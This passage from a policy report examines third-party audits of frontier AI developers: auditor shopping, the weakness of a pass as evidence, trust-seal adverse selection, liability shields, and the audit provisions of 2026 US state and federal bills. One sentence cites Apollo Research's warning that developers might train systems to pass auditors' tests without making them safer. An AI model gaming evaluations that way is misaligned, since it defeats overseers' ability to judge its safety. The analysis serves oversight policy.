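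OpenAI's decisions about which assessors to invite back will be more informative. It can make them after Transluce's six-week pilot and Apollo Research's four-month one. If it kept the assessors that found little and dropped those that found a lot, as X appeared to do when it replaced FTI, Scholl's supporters would have their first example of this from frontier AI. But with only four assessors, each doing a different job, outsiders would find it hard to tell such a choice from an ordinary change of plan unless OpenAI had to publish its reasons.

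## What a passed audit changes for developers, courts and the public

A weak audit can displace a better protection in four ways. Buyers may stop asking questions, courts may treat the developer more leniently, lawmakers may feel less need to act, and the developer may relax its own checks. Researchers have studied the effects on buyers and lawmakers in fields other than AI, but the claims about courts and developers rest mostly on argument.

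### How much a pass should reassure anyone

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 AI systems are dangerous. An auditor passes all 900 safe systems and 80 of the dangerous ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a passed system is dangerous:

P(dangerous | pass) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9) = 80 / 980 ≈ 8.2%

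In this example, the chance that the system is dangerous was 10% before the audit, and a pass reduces that chance by less than a fifth. Someone who reads "passed" as "safe" thinks the risk is gone. A fail is much more informative, because only dangerous systems fail.

| Share of dangerous systems that the auditor passes | Chance that a passed system is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 80% | 8.2% |
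| 50% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 2.2% |
| 1% | 0.1% |

Auditor shopping makes a pass even weaker evidence of safety. If developers could take a failed system to a second, equally lenient auditor whose errors were independent of the first's, 96 of the 100 dangerous systems would pass, and a system that passed would have a 9.6% chance of being dangerous.

Whether the misreading does harm depends on what buyers would have done without the audit. Suppose that 80 of 100 dangerous systems pass the audit and the rest stay off the market, and that hospitals and other buyers normally test systems themselves and reject half of the dangerous ones. Without the audit, 50 dangerous systems come into use. With it, 40 do if buyers keep testing as before, but 80 do if they see the pass and stop testing. Buyers can test a little less carefully and the audit will still reduce the number of dangerous systems in use, as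 long as they reject more than 37.5% of the dangerous systems that pass.

Buyers who never tested anything have no checks to give up, so for them the audit cuts the number from 100 to 80. Many customers of frontier developers may be in this position, since they can't do much testing of their own. They could still end up worse off if they trusted a system with riskier work because it had passed.

### Website trust seals

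In the 2000s many websites paid to display seals from private "trust authorities", which certified that the sites met certain standards, mostly on privacy. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether certified sites deserved more trust than others. He studied about half a million of the most popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he was on. SiteAdvisor's software signed up at websites to count the junk mail that followed, and installed their programs to look for spyware.

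| | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known authority, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms. Sites with the stricter BBBOnLine seal did better than average, but only three of them were untrustworthy, which is too few to show how much better.

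About 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy ones. This could happen without TRUSTe making any site worse. A famous shop can do without a seal, but an obscure site that sends its users a lot of junk mail has a strong reason to want one, and could get it fairly easily because TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own accounts of their practices. Economists call this adverse selection. Edelman shows that a certificate is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to hold it.

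TRUSTe seems to have declined gradually. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006, although Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour. He attributes the decline to respectable early members giving the seal a good name, which worse sites could exploit until users noticed. TRUSTe had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 without requiring a member to change anything in response.

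BBBOnLine investigated applicants more thoroughly and built up a backlog. It had issued only 631 certificates and later closed its privacy seal to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. This is close to what Scholl predicts, since the quicker, less careful authority won more of the business.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of these findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a certificate and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman's figures, because he compared certified sites with other sites, not with the same sites before certification. TRUSTe may have improved bad applicants without making them as good as the average site.

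SiteAdvisor also tested for things that TRUSTe never promised. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still comply with TRUSTe's rules. Edelman thinks users took the seal as a general sign of good practice. If so, it misled them even when TRUSTe applied its rules correctly. He did not measure what users believed, but he cites Baye and Morgan's finding that merchants with seals on price-comparison sites could charge more without losing customers.

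### Would the same thing happen with AI audits?

Under a voluntary scheme, certified systems could be more likely to be dangerous than uncertified ones. If developers submitted half of the dangerous systems among the 1,000 invented ones but only a fifth of the safe ones, the same auditor would pass 40 dangerous systems and 180 safe ones. A certified system would then have an 18% chance of being dangerous, compared with about 8% for an uncertified one. The opposite could happen if the audit were hard enough to deter developers of dangerous systems.

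If the law makes every developer buy an audit, dangerous systems can't be over-represented among the applicants. A pass could still be almost no evidence of safety, but it would be evidence of danger only if auditors failed safe systems more often than dangerous ones. Developers of dangerous systems could still choose different auditors from developers of safe ones, so the public would need to know who issued each pass.

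Frontier developers are also few and mostly well known, unlike the sites in Edelman's study. A large customer can look up a developer's record of incidents, which few web users could do for an obscure site. Nobody can repeat Edelman's comparison for frontier AI yet, because hardly any developers have certificates.

But people can easily misread an AI audit. On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord in which large AI companies committed to outside assessment of their safeguards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may assess the companies or what independence requires. She warns that if an assessor agrees to a narrow scope, customers may mistake its limited findings for a broader endorsement. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so she stands to gain from stricter qualifications, but the seals show that the danger is real.

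Critics call it audit washing when a company uses an inadequate audit to claim credit for safety or legality it has not achieved. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* gives an example from privacy. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) often requires companies that settle privacy cases to get an outside assessment. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, even though courts had ruled against the company during the period the assessment covered, including in cases suggesting that Google had broken wiretapping laws. Such assessments measure a company against its own goals, much as Illinois will measure AI developers against their own promises.

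### The argument over liability protection

A certificate can also affect what happens after an accident if the law gives verified developers some protection in court. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), the stick is ordinary liability, the carrot is immunity in return for audits and disclosure, and the net is no-fault compensation, which pays victims quickly without deciding who was to blame.

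Supporters of the legal incentive say that developers need a reason to volunteer for audits. Fathom counts legal clarity among the incentives, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers*. An audit might also prevent an accident, whereas a lawsuit comes only after people are hurt. And a developer that has spent heavily on safety may reasonably want to know in advance that a court will take this into account.

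The law professor Gabriel Weil makes the opposing case in AI Frontiers. He argues that a developer facing full liability has a reason to reduce risk in any way that is worth the money. A liability shield replaces this with a reason to do only "what earns the shield".

Suppose that better monitoring would cost a developer $5 million and cut the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point. If the developer expected to pay 60% of the damage, the monitoring would save it $6 million on average, so the developer would buy it. If a certificate made victims' cases harder to win, and the developer therefore expected to pay only 30%, the saving would fall to $3 million. The developer would then buy the monitoring only if the verifier insisted on it, so the verifier would have to think of every precaution that liability would otherwise have encouraged.

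This objection is weaker if victims would rarely win even without a presumption that the developer took reasonable care. Proving that a developer was careless can be difficult. Audits can even help victims. According to *Liability Rules and Standards*, by the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, information produced to hold AI companies accountable can make cases easier to bring, and can also help defendants show that their procedures were sound. But a victim benefits from an audit report only if the court can see it and does not treat the pass as conclusive proof of reasonable care.

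Victims may not be able to sue the auditor either. TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certificates, and BBBOnLine disclaimed liability for its listings. Edelman suggested making such authorities liable for their worst mistakes when negligent. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) gives one reason not to go as far as strict liability for AI auditors: terms such as "fairness" and "explainability" have no settled definitions, unlike the principles of accounting. This is probably also a reason not to reward developers automatically for passing an audit.

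The case for protecting audited developers from liability is strongest when the scheme is voluntary and the audit is strict. A strict verifier would demand many of the precautions that liability encourages, and developers might not volunteer without a reward. If audits are compulsory, the state doesn't need to reward developers for taking part, and if audits are weak, victims give up some of their rights for very little in return. California's rule that an audit is relevant but not conclusive avoids most of this danger. A no-fault fund could compensate the victims of a certified system, but it would not restore the developer's incentive to be careful unless riskier developers paid more into it.

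There is little evidence yet about how judges would treat these audits, because California has not designated its first verifiers. The trust seals offer one reason not to let a private body's finding decide a legal case. In 2004 TRUSTe investigated complaints about Gratis Internet and cleared it. The New York attorney general later sued Gratis, and the case revealed that the company had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, contrary to its privacy policy.

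### Do audits make lawmakers less likely to act?

Because lawmakers have limited time, they may give lower priority to an industry that appears to be dealing with a problem. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) tested this in experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. When told about fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes, all three groups became less keen on strict regulation, but only if nearly every company in the industry had joined.

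That condition would be hard to meet in an industry with thousands of companies, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. If they all signed up to the same weak audit, the effect could be stronger than in most industries. However, the experiments were about the environment and measured people's views, not whether a law passed.

*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* found in two studies that when companies announced changes to their practices, public support for making those changes compulsory could instead increase, depending on people's politics. A developer that hires an auditor may persuade some voters that audits are affordable and that its rivals should have to buy them too.

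The trust seals are a real case of government holding back from regulation. According to Edelman, the companies that founded TRUSTe wanted private certification as an alternative to threatened FTC regulation. In 1999 the FTC endorsed private trust authorities over comprehensive rules for online privacy, naming both TRUSTe and BBBOnLine in its report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had helped to found TRUSTe, told the FTC it was time to move away from strict self-regulation. The FTC might have held back even without the seals, so this history doesn't prove that they prevented regulation.

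AI audits did not stop lawmakers from acting in 2026, when Illinois made them compulsory and California's agencies recommended doing the same. The greater risk may come later, if legislators decide that a weak audit law has solved the problem and do not strengthen it.

### The developer's own checks

Developers might also become careless if they expect someone else to find their mistakes. In its 2023 account of the limits of auditing, Apollo Research warned that AI companies might feel free to neglect their own safety work and use auditors as "legal shields" after an accident. Developers might also train their systems to pass the auditor's tests, which could make a system look safer without making it safer.

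Apollo Research also described how audits could have the opposite effect, since a company that expects consequences for failing an audit may be more careful beforehand. Both effects are plausible, and neither Apollo's account nor the history of trust seals shows which is larger.

A weak audit can make up for only a small relaxation in a developer's own checks. Suppose those checks miss 20% of dangerous faults and an auditor misses 80% of those, so that 16% of all dangerous faults get through. If the developer relaxes until its checks miss more than 25%, over 20% will get through, which is more than if there had been no audit. If the auditor missed only 10% of the faults left to it, fewer would get through than with no audit, even if the developer stopped checking altogether.

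### What a poor audit can still achieve

Defenders of early, imperfect audits can reply that auditors have to start somewhere. Apollo Research argues that an audit doesn't need to find every flaw to be worthwhile, since finding some reduces the risk. In the example of 1,000 systems, even the lenient auditor caught 20 dangerous ones. But catching them helps only if somebody stops them from being used, and Apollo accepts that auditors' recommendations need legal authority behind them.

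Facebook, now called Meta, shows what can happen without that authority. In 2018 it commissioned a civil rights audit from outside lawyers, who in their 89-page report of July 2020 called some of the company's decisions serious setbacks for civil rights. Facebook promised to adopt more of their proposals, but not all of them, and nobody could make it do so. The German Marshall Fund notes that a whistleblower's disclosures in 2021 renewed criticism of the same shortcomings. The auditors were independent and exposed real problems, so the weakness was in the follow-up.

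Requiring audits by law is not enough if the requirements are too limited. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology says it appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

Even an audit that finds no problems creates a record. If a system later causes harm, investigators can see what the developer told the auditor and which tests the auditor left out, provided that the auditor keeps its evidence and courts and regulators have access to it. Published reports should also list what the auditor did not examine, as Desai recommends, so that readers don't assume an unmentioned danger was ruled out. Edelman proposed that regulators publish complaints about certified websites. They could do the same for AI by listing incident reports beside each developer's certificate.

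It is reasonable to hope that early audits will build skills, given the shortage of qualified people that Irwin describes. Freedman and Hadfield add in Fortune that insurers now lack a trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic risks. But what auditors learn depends on the kind of audit. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* of "checkbox exercises" that produce false confidence, and an auditor who spends two years on those may learn mainly how to fill in forms. Auditors would learn more if regulators told them whenever a system they had passed went wrong and let them see the evidence they had missed.

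## What the audit laws and bills of 2026 require

An audit's effects depend largely on the law behind it. Illinois is the only US state to have made audits of frontier developers compulsory, through its General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require them nationally. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment to an economic development bill, and the New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026) would add state requirements. Connecticut is preparing a voluntary pilot. The FRONTIER Act and the Massachusetts amendment each provide for an audit of whether the developer follows the rules and a separate judgement of its risks.

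| Check | Is it compulsory? | Who picks the auditor? | Who pays? | What is the standard? | Who sees the result? | What follows a bad finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit (law, from 2028) | Yes, for large developers | The developer | The developer | State disclosure rules and the developer's own framework | The public and the state, with redactions | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
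| FRONTIER Act audit (bill) | Yes, for large developers | The developer | The developer | The developer's own framework | The public, with redactions; the Commerce Department, in full | A fine of up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act assessment (bill) | Yes, for very large developers | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Not stated, presumably the developer | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | The public, with redactions; the federal government, in full | Recommended fixes; an emergency order if the danger is imminent |
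| Massachusetts audit (bill) | Yes, for large developers | The developer | The developer, unless the state arranges other funding | State disclosure rules and the developer's own framework | The public and the state, with redactions | The amendment sets no specific consequence |
| Massachusetts evaluation (bill) | Yes, for large developers | The developer | The developer, unless the state arranges other funding | The evaluator's own judgement of each catastrophic risk | The public, with redactions | Publication of the evaluator's criticisms |
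| New York verification (bill) | Yes, for large developers | The developer, from accredited verifiers after 2028 | The developer | The developer's own framework | The public, in summary; the state, in full on request | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Connecticut pilot (law, from July 2027) | No | The official summary does not say, but the state approves up to five verifiers | The official summary does not say | State laws on AI and data privacy | The official summary does not say | The official summary does not say |

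Every compulsory measure lets the developer pick its own auditor. Only Massachusetts provides for anyone else to pay, and only if the state finds the money. All of the measures therefore keep the arrangement Scholl objects to. They differ in what the auditor must judge, how much a lenient auditor has to lose, and how easily a developer can hide or ignore a bad report.

### Keeping promises and limiting risk

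Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Illinois Act defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover ten subjects, including cybersecurity, outside assessment and the dangers of models the developer uses only internally. The developer decides what to promise on each subject, and an auditor checks every year whether it has "substantially complied".

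The audit covers slightly more than the developer's promises. The same part of the Act requires reports on new models and forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could object if a developer called a model safe when the developer's tests suggested otherwise. But the Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the developer has accepted too much risk.

This can penalise developers for promising more tests. Suppose Firm A promises to test for ten dangers and tests for nine, while Firm B promises to test for five and does so. Firm A has tested for more dangers, but only Firm A has broken its framework, and Illinois could fine it. A developer that expects a bad audit can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

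Compliance audits are easier to check than judgements of risk. If a developer has promised to respond to a security breach within 24 hours, two honest auditors should agree on whether it did, and a regulator can easily check their work. A lenient auditor therefore has less room to help its client, much as New York's garages had less room to pass a dirty car when the test was harder to fake. This advantage disappears if the promise is vague, because an auditor checking a promise of "appropriate" safeguards has to decide what is appropriate.

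The New York bill would require verifiers to point out where a framework needs more clarity and detail before anyone can properly assess compliance. They would also report whether the developer's public statements about catastrophic risk conflict with what they found. A developer could still ignore a request for more detail, but readers would at least know that its promises were hard to test.

The FRONTIER Act would also require a verifier to judge whether the safeguards at each of the largest companies are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is.

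Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is expected to bring $50 billion of benefits and that a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion. On a simple reading of the bill, the model is acceptable if the chance of a catastrophe is below 2.5%. A verifier would approve of the safeguards if it put the chance at 2% but not if it put it at 3%, and nobody can yet estimate such a chance that precisely. If the expected benefits were $200 billion, even a 9% chance would be acceptable, so an optimistic sales forecast could make a dangerous model look better.

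This is the question the public most wants answered, but it also gives developers the most room to shop for an auditor. A developer could look for a verifier that is optimistic about AI, and the verifier would not have to be dishonest. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for assessments within 180 days, and these could narrow the range of acceptable methods.

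The Massachusetts amendment would require evaluations but sets no pass mark. At least once every 120 days, an evaluator would make its own assessment of each type of catastrophic risk and consider how far the developer's models can automate AI research. The evaluator would also review the developer's risk report, which the developer must renew at least every 180 days, and state whether it disagrees with any of the report's claims.

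This kind of evaluation is harder to misread than a certificate because its result is an argument that other experts can examine. It is close to the published, scientific style of investigation that Cotra favours. But an evaluator could write a long and worrying report without saying that the developer should stop.

### Which developers the rules cover

The FRONTIER Act would require annual compliance audits of "large" developers, those that have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The assessment of risk would apply only to "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Both categories include only developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than a set amount of computing power.

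The federal thresholds count spending, so they would cover some companies that Illinois law does not. A laboratory that spends $2 billion a year and earns $100 million would need a compliance audit under the federal bill but not under Illinois law. It would still not be subject to the judgement of risk, however dangerous its model was. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

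The duty to hire a licensed verifier would begin a year after the department first licensed one able to take on the work. If no applicant qualified, it would never begin. This is safer than forcing officials to license somebody, as critics feared California's original plan would do, but it could leave the largest developers with only a compliance audit for years. If only one verifier qualified, it would have no competitors for developers to switch to during the first federal assessments.

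### Rules for choosing and paying auditors

The Illinois Act bars a developer and its auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, and forbids fees that depend on the audit's result. The auditor must be competent and have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety, but the state has no licence or register of approved auditors. The Attorney General can fine a developer for having no audit, but the Act sets no penalty for an auditor that does a poor one. A lenient auditor could lose its reputation, but the state could not take away its right to work. This makes the Act the compulsory measure most exposed to Scholl's objection.

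The rule on financial interests may also have a gap, because it does not expressly forbid an auditor from selling the developer other services, as Arthur Andersen did with Enron. The auditor must disclose conflicts of interest in its report, so readers might learn of such a contract, but only after the audit.

The Massachusetts amendment is stricter. It requires auditors and evaluators to be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the developer. Before accepting the work, they must send the state attorney general a signed statement of their funding and any other recent work for the same company. These statements would also make auditor shopping harder to hide, because the attorney general would have a record of each firm that agreed to do the work, including any the developer later dropped.

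It is unclear how a firm funded by developers' fees could be financially independent of them. An evaluator with one client plainly would not be, but the amendment does not limit the share of an evaluator's income that can come from a single developer. It partly addresses the problem by letting the attorney general arrange government or pooled funding. Until that funding exists, developers could pay evaluators at reasonable market rates.

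The attorney general could also publish ratings of evaluators, based partly on the rigour of their reasoning and their record of finding serious risks. Customers and insurers could then tell strict evaluators from lax ones. However, the state would not have to publish ratings, and they could take account of feedback from frontier developers, who may dislike rigorous evaluations.

In New York, a developer could hire any verifier until the end of 2028, regardless of competence, provided neither had a financial stake in the other. From 2029, it would have to choose one that a state office had accredited for its expertise and its handling of conflicts of interest. The office could also bar a verifier's staff from taking jobs with frontier developers for a period after they leave the verifier, which would reduce the temptation Bak-Coleman describes.

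The delay gives the state time to learn what good verification looks like. But developers and verifiers would have formed relationships by then, and officials might hesitate to refuse accreditation to a firm that had done the work for two years. The New York bill's express ban on shared financial stakes also applies only before 2029, so the office would have to put a similar ban in its own rules.

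None of these measures requires a developer to explain why it changed auditors or limits how often it can change them. A developer that disliked its verifier's report could hire a different verifier for the next one, as X did when it replaced FTI.

### What a lenient verifier could lose

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license a verifier only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate. The department would have to revoke the licence if the verifier lost its independence, used obsolete methods, or had checked models that turned out to lack acceptable safeguards.

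A verifier could avoid revocation on that last ground by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make. This defense is probably the bill's best answer to Scholl's argument, because it protects a verifier that reports a fault even if the developer ignores the report.

The rule works in much the same way as Bova and colleagues' vigilant incentives, and it too depends on the government discovering what the verifier missed. The bill would help by letting the department order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings. But it sets no schedule for these assessments and does not require a different verifier to carry them out. Verifiers might also protect themselves by listing every fault they could think of, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

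The bill weakens these incentives by protecting licensed verifiers from lawsuits. If a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the verifier only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $10 billion in a cyberattack could recover nothing from the verifier, even if the verifier had lied. The bill forbids verifiers from knowingly making material misrepresentations but sets no fine, although they could lose their licences.

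Without immunity, the threat of huge claims could drive careful verifiers away. But complete protection from property damage claims goes far beyond what is needed to prevent that. In the earlier invented example, removing the verifier's liability would mean that deterring it required a 20% chance of being caught, up from 5%.

The FRONTIER Act would at least produce evidence about whether Scholl is right. Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, would report every year on the number of verifiers, their capacity, obstacles to new entrants and threats to their independence from the AI industry. However, the bill treats a "competitive and robust" market as the goal and does not require the office to compare how strict rival verifiers are.

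### Access and redactions

Each compulsory measure includes a legal right of access for auditors, which METR lacked at OpenAI, but the rights vary. Illinois gives auditors the "materials" reasonably necessary for their work, but does not expressly let them interview staff or test a model. In Massachusetts, evaluators could use the developer's most capable models, and the developer would have to give reasonable answers to their relevant questions. Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act could also examine systems and speak to staff, and would have to describe any important limits on their access.

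Illinois lets developers restrict auditors' note-taking and copying to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Some restrictions are sensible, since an auditor's laptop could be a good target for spies. But an auditor that cannot keep notes will struggle to defend its findings if the developer disputes them. The FRONTIER Act would require restrictions on licensed verifiers to be reasonable and narrowly tailored, but it sets no such limit on restrictions in its compliance audits.

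Developers could also redact reports before publishing them. The Illinois Act requires a developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report. The state emergency agency and the Attorney General are entitled only to the redacted version, so they may have to decide whether the developer broke the law without seeing what it removed. The Act also has no rule against dismissing an auditor before it delivers a report, and the 30 days don't begin until the developer receives one.

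The bills are better on this point. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed verifier would send each assessment to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so a developer could not suppress a bad report by refusing to accept it. The department and the US Attorney General could see the full text, and officials could challenge redactions they thought too broad.

The Massachusetts amendment would require the evaluator to publish its evaluation report and judge whether the developer's redactions to its own risk report were appropriate. The New York bill would require the verifier to publish a summary within 60 days of finishing and check whether the developer's redactions in its published safety documents were lawful. It would also let the state inspect the verifier's full report. These rules would make it harder for a developer to control what people learn from an audit, whether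 or not auditors compete.

An annual compliance audit could also be months out of date when a customer reads it. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers would report at least every six months. They would also have to file a supplementary report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid. The supplementary report would do more than a fixed timetable to prevent false assurance, provided the verifier was monitoring closely enough to notice the change.

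### After a bad report

A developer in Illinois that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The smallest company the Illinois Act covers earns $500 million a year, so a $1 million fine is 0.2% of its annual revenue. In the earlier invented example, a single day's delay cost the developer $2 million. Fines of this size may encourage paperwork, but they are unlikely to persuade a developer to postpone an important release.

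The FRONTIER Act counts each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation, so its $1 million fines could add up quickly. After a critical assessment, the developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or plans to do about the recommendations. The verifier then has seven days to say whether that response is adequate. The Commerce Department must receive the main findings and the verifier's opinion within 30 days of the original report.

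The developer could complete all these steps and still leave the problem unfixed, because the bill does not generally require developers to adopt a verifier's recommendations. It does require the department to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Until those rules exist, a developer might pay a strict verifier and publish its criticisms without acting on them.

If the verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with the possibility of renewal. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

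If a model's risks outweighed its benefits but were not imminent, the government would have much weaker powers. The bill's definition may narrow this gap, because it counts a "present or impending" catastrophic risk as imminent, and a Secretary could argue that almost any serious risk from a model already in use is present. A verifier might also hesitate to trigger such a drastic response, especially if the developer were due to choose its next verifier a few months later.

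Under the Massachusetts amendment, an unfavourable evaluation has no direct consequence. Its effect depends on publicity and on what regulators, customers or courts do with the report. Facebook's civil rights audit shows how little publicity can achieve when nobody has the authority to act on the findings.

None of these four texts gives a developer legal protection for passing an audit. The Illinois text expressly preserves people's existing rights and remedies. The argument that verification lets developers escape liability is therefore much weaker against these measures than it was against California's original SB 813.

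### Voluntary and lighter schemes

The Connecticut General Assembly's official analysis of Senate Bill 5 (2026) describes a pilot to test whether outside verification can help ensure compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five verifiers. A research institute would then assess the pilot and make recommendations. Fathom calls the pilot voluntary and places it in a different bill, HB 5222.

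The governor signed that bill on 14 May, and the pilot begins on 1 July 2027, according to BABL AI, an AI auditing firm that may gain business from such laws. The pilot could be a useful test of Scholl's thesis, since several approved verifiers might do similar work. The institute would learn most if it gave each verifier the same system and compared the results. If it only counted how many developers took part, the most lenient verifier might look the most successful.

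September's White House accord has no such built-in review. It calls on large developers to get outside assessments, monitor risks and set up internal controls. According to Desai, an independent committee of each company's board would oversee the findings and the company's response. The accord doesn't define independence, so a developer might even hire the firm that designed its controls to assess them.

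Desai's proposed remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of auditors' work. Her own assurance firm could probably meet such rules more easily than a new competitor could. The rules could still be good, but a legislator should ask whether a small research group like METR could comply with them.

Anthropic has circulated its own federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026. The bill would not require evaluators to hold a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would instead let the Secretary of Commerce act first and defend the decision in court later.

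Without licences, Anthropic's scheme would lack the main threat that might keep a verifier strict, which is losing its licence. Small research groups could start work more easily, which matters while so few people have the skills. But a developer could also choose from more evaluators, including some that no regulator had examined. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress.

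### Will the bills become law?

The federal proposal has already become narrower. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June, combined independent verification with transparency rules and whistleblower protections, and had a separate part on CAISI. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, keeps verification and transparency but drops the whistleblower protections. This is a loss for auditors, because an employee may be the only person who can tell them that a developer has withheld something. Illinois does protect employees who report serious dangers or violations to the authorities.

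The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a record of the bill's progress, shows that it is in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Irwin reported in November that it was unlikely to pass in the current Congress. Two other representatives, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, are writing a bill that would have the government do some of the verification until there are enough private verifiers.

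Massachusetts has the nearest deadline. The state Senate passed its economic development bill with the AI provisions on 24 July, but the House version has none, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). Six negotiators have been trying to reconcile the two versions since 30 July. The bill dies if the chambers do not agree by 5 January 2027. In early December, the House budget chair said lawmakers might not finish all 12 bills then under negotiation, while his Senate counterpart was optimistic.

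Anthropic supports the Massachusetts proposal, while OpenAI has objected to its AI provisions, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. If the proposal passes, companies that already qualify would have to undergo audits and evaluations from 1 January 2027. The attorney general would have a year to write the plan that includes standards for evaluators, so the first evaluations could take place before those standards exist.

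New York's bill was introduced on 29 July and went to the Assembly's Science and Technology Committee. It would restore a requirement for outside audits. Irwin notes that the original draft of the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, included this requirement, but lawmakers dropped it before the governor signed the law.

SB 315 passed much more easily in Illinois, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Compliance audits are evidently easier to agree on than judgements of acceptable risk, perhaps because they let developers set their own limits.

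Congress could still override Illinois's audit requirement. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in several areas, including third-party audits of catastrophic risk. It would probably displace the Massachusetts and New York requirements too. For the largest developers, a similar federal audit and a much more demanding assessment would replace Illinois's compliance audit. But a developer with $600 million in annual revenue and less than $1 billion in AI spending over three years would no longer face a compulsory audit.

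## Ways to make auditors answer to someone other than the client

Every compulsory audit in the American laws and bills of 2026 lets the developer choose the auditor. The best evidence on what happens when someone else chooses comes from Gujarat, India. Four economists worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the audit rules for a random selection of about half the factories in a group, and kept the existing rules for the rest.

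### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit. Those in the study hired and paid private firms, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The scheme had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed a certificate, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for filing false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

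*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) showed that these safeguards had largely failed. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% were over it. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

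The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers made four changes for 233 of them.

| Change | How it worked | Why it might fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Each plant had to use the auditor that the researchers gave it | An auditor with too low a fee would still skip measurements |
| Central payment | A common fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit | Plants could still choose a lenient auditor, and auditors could pocket the money |
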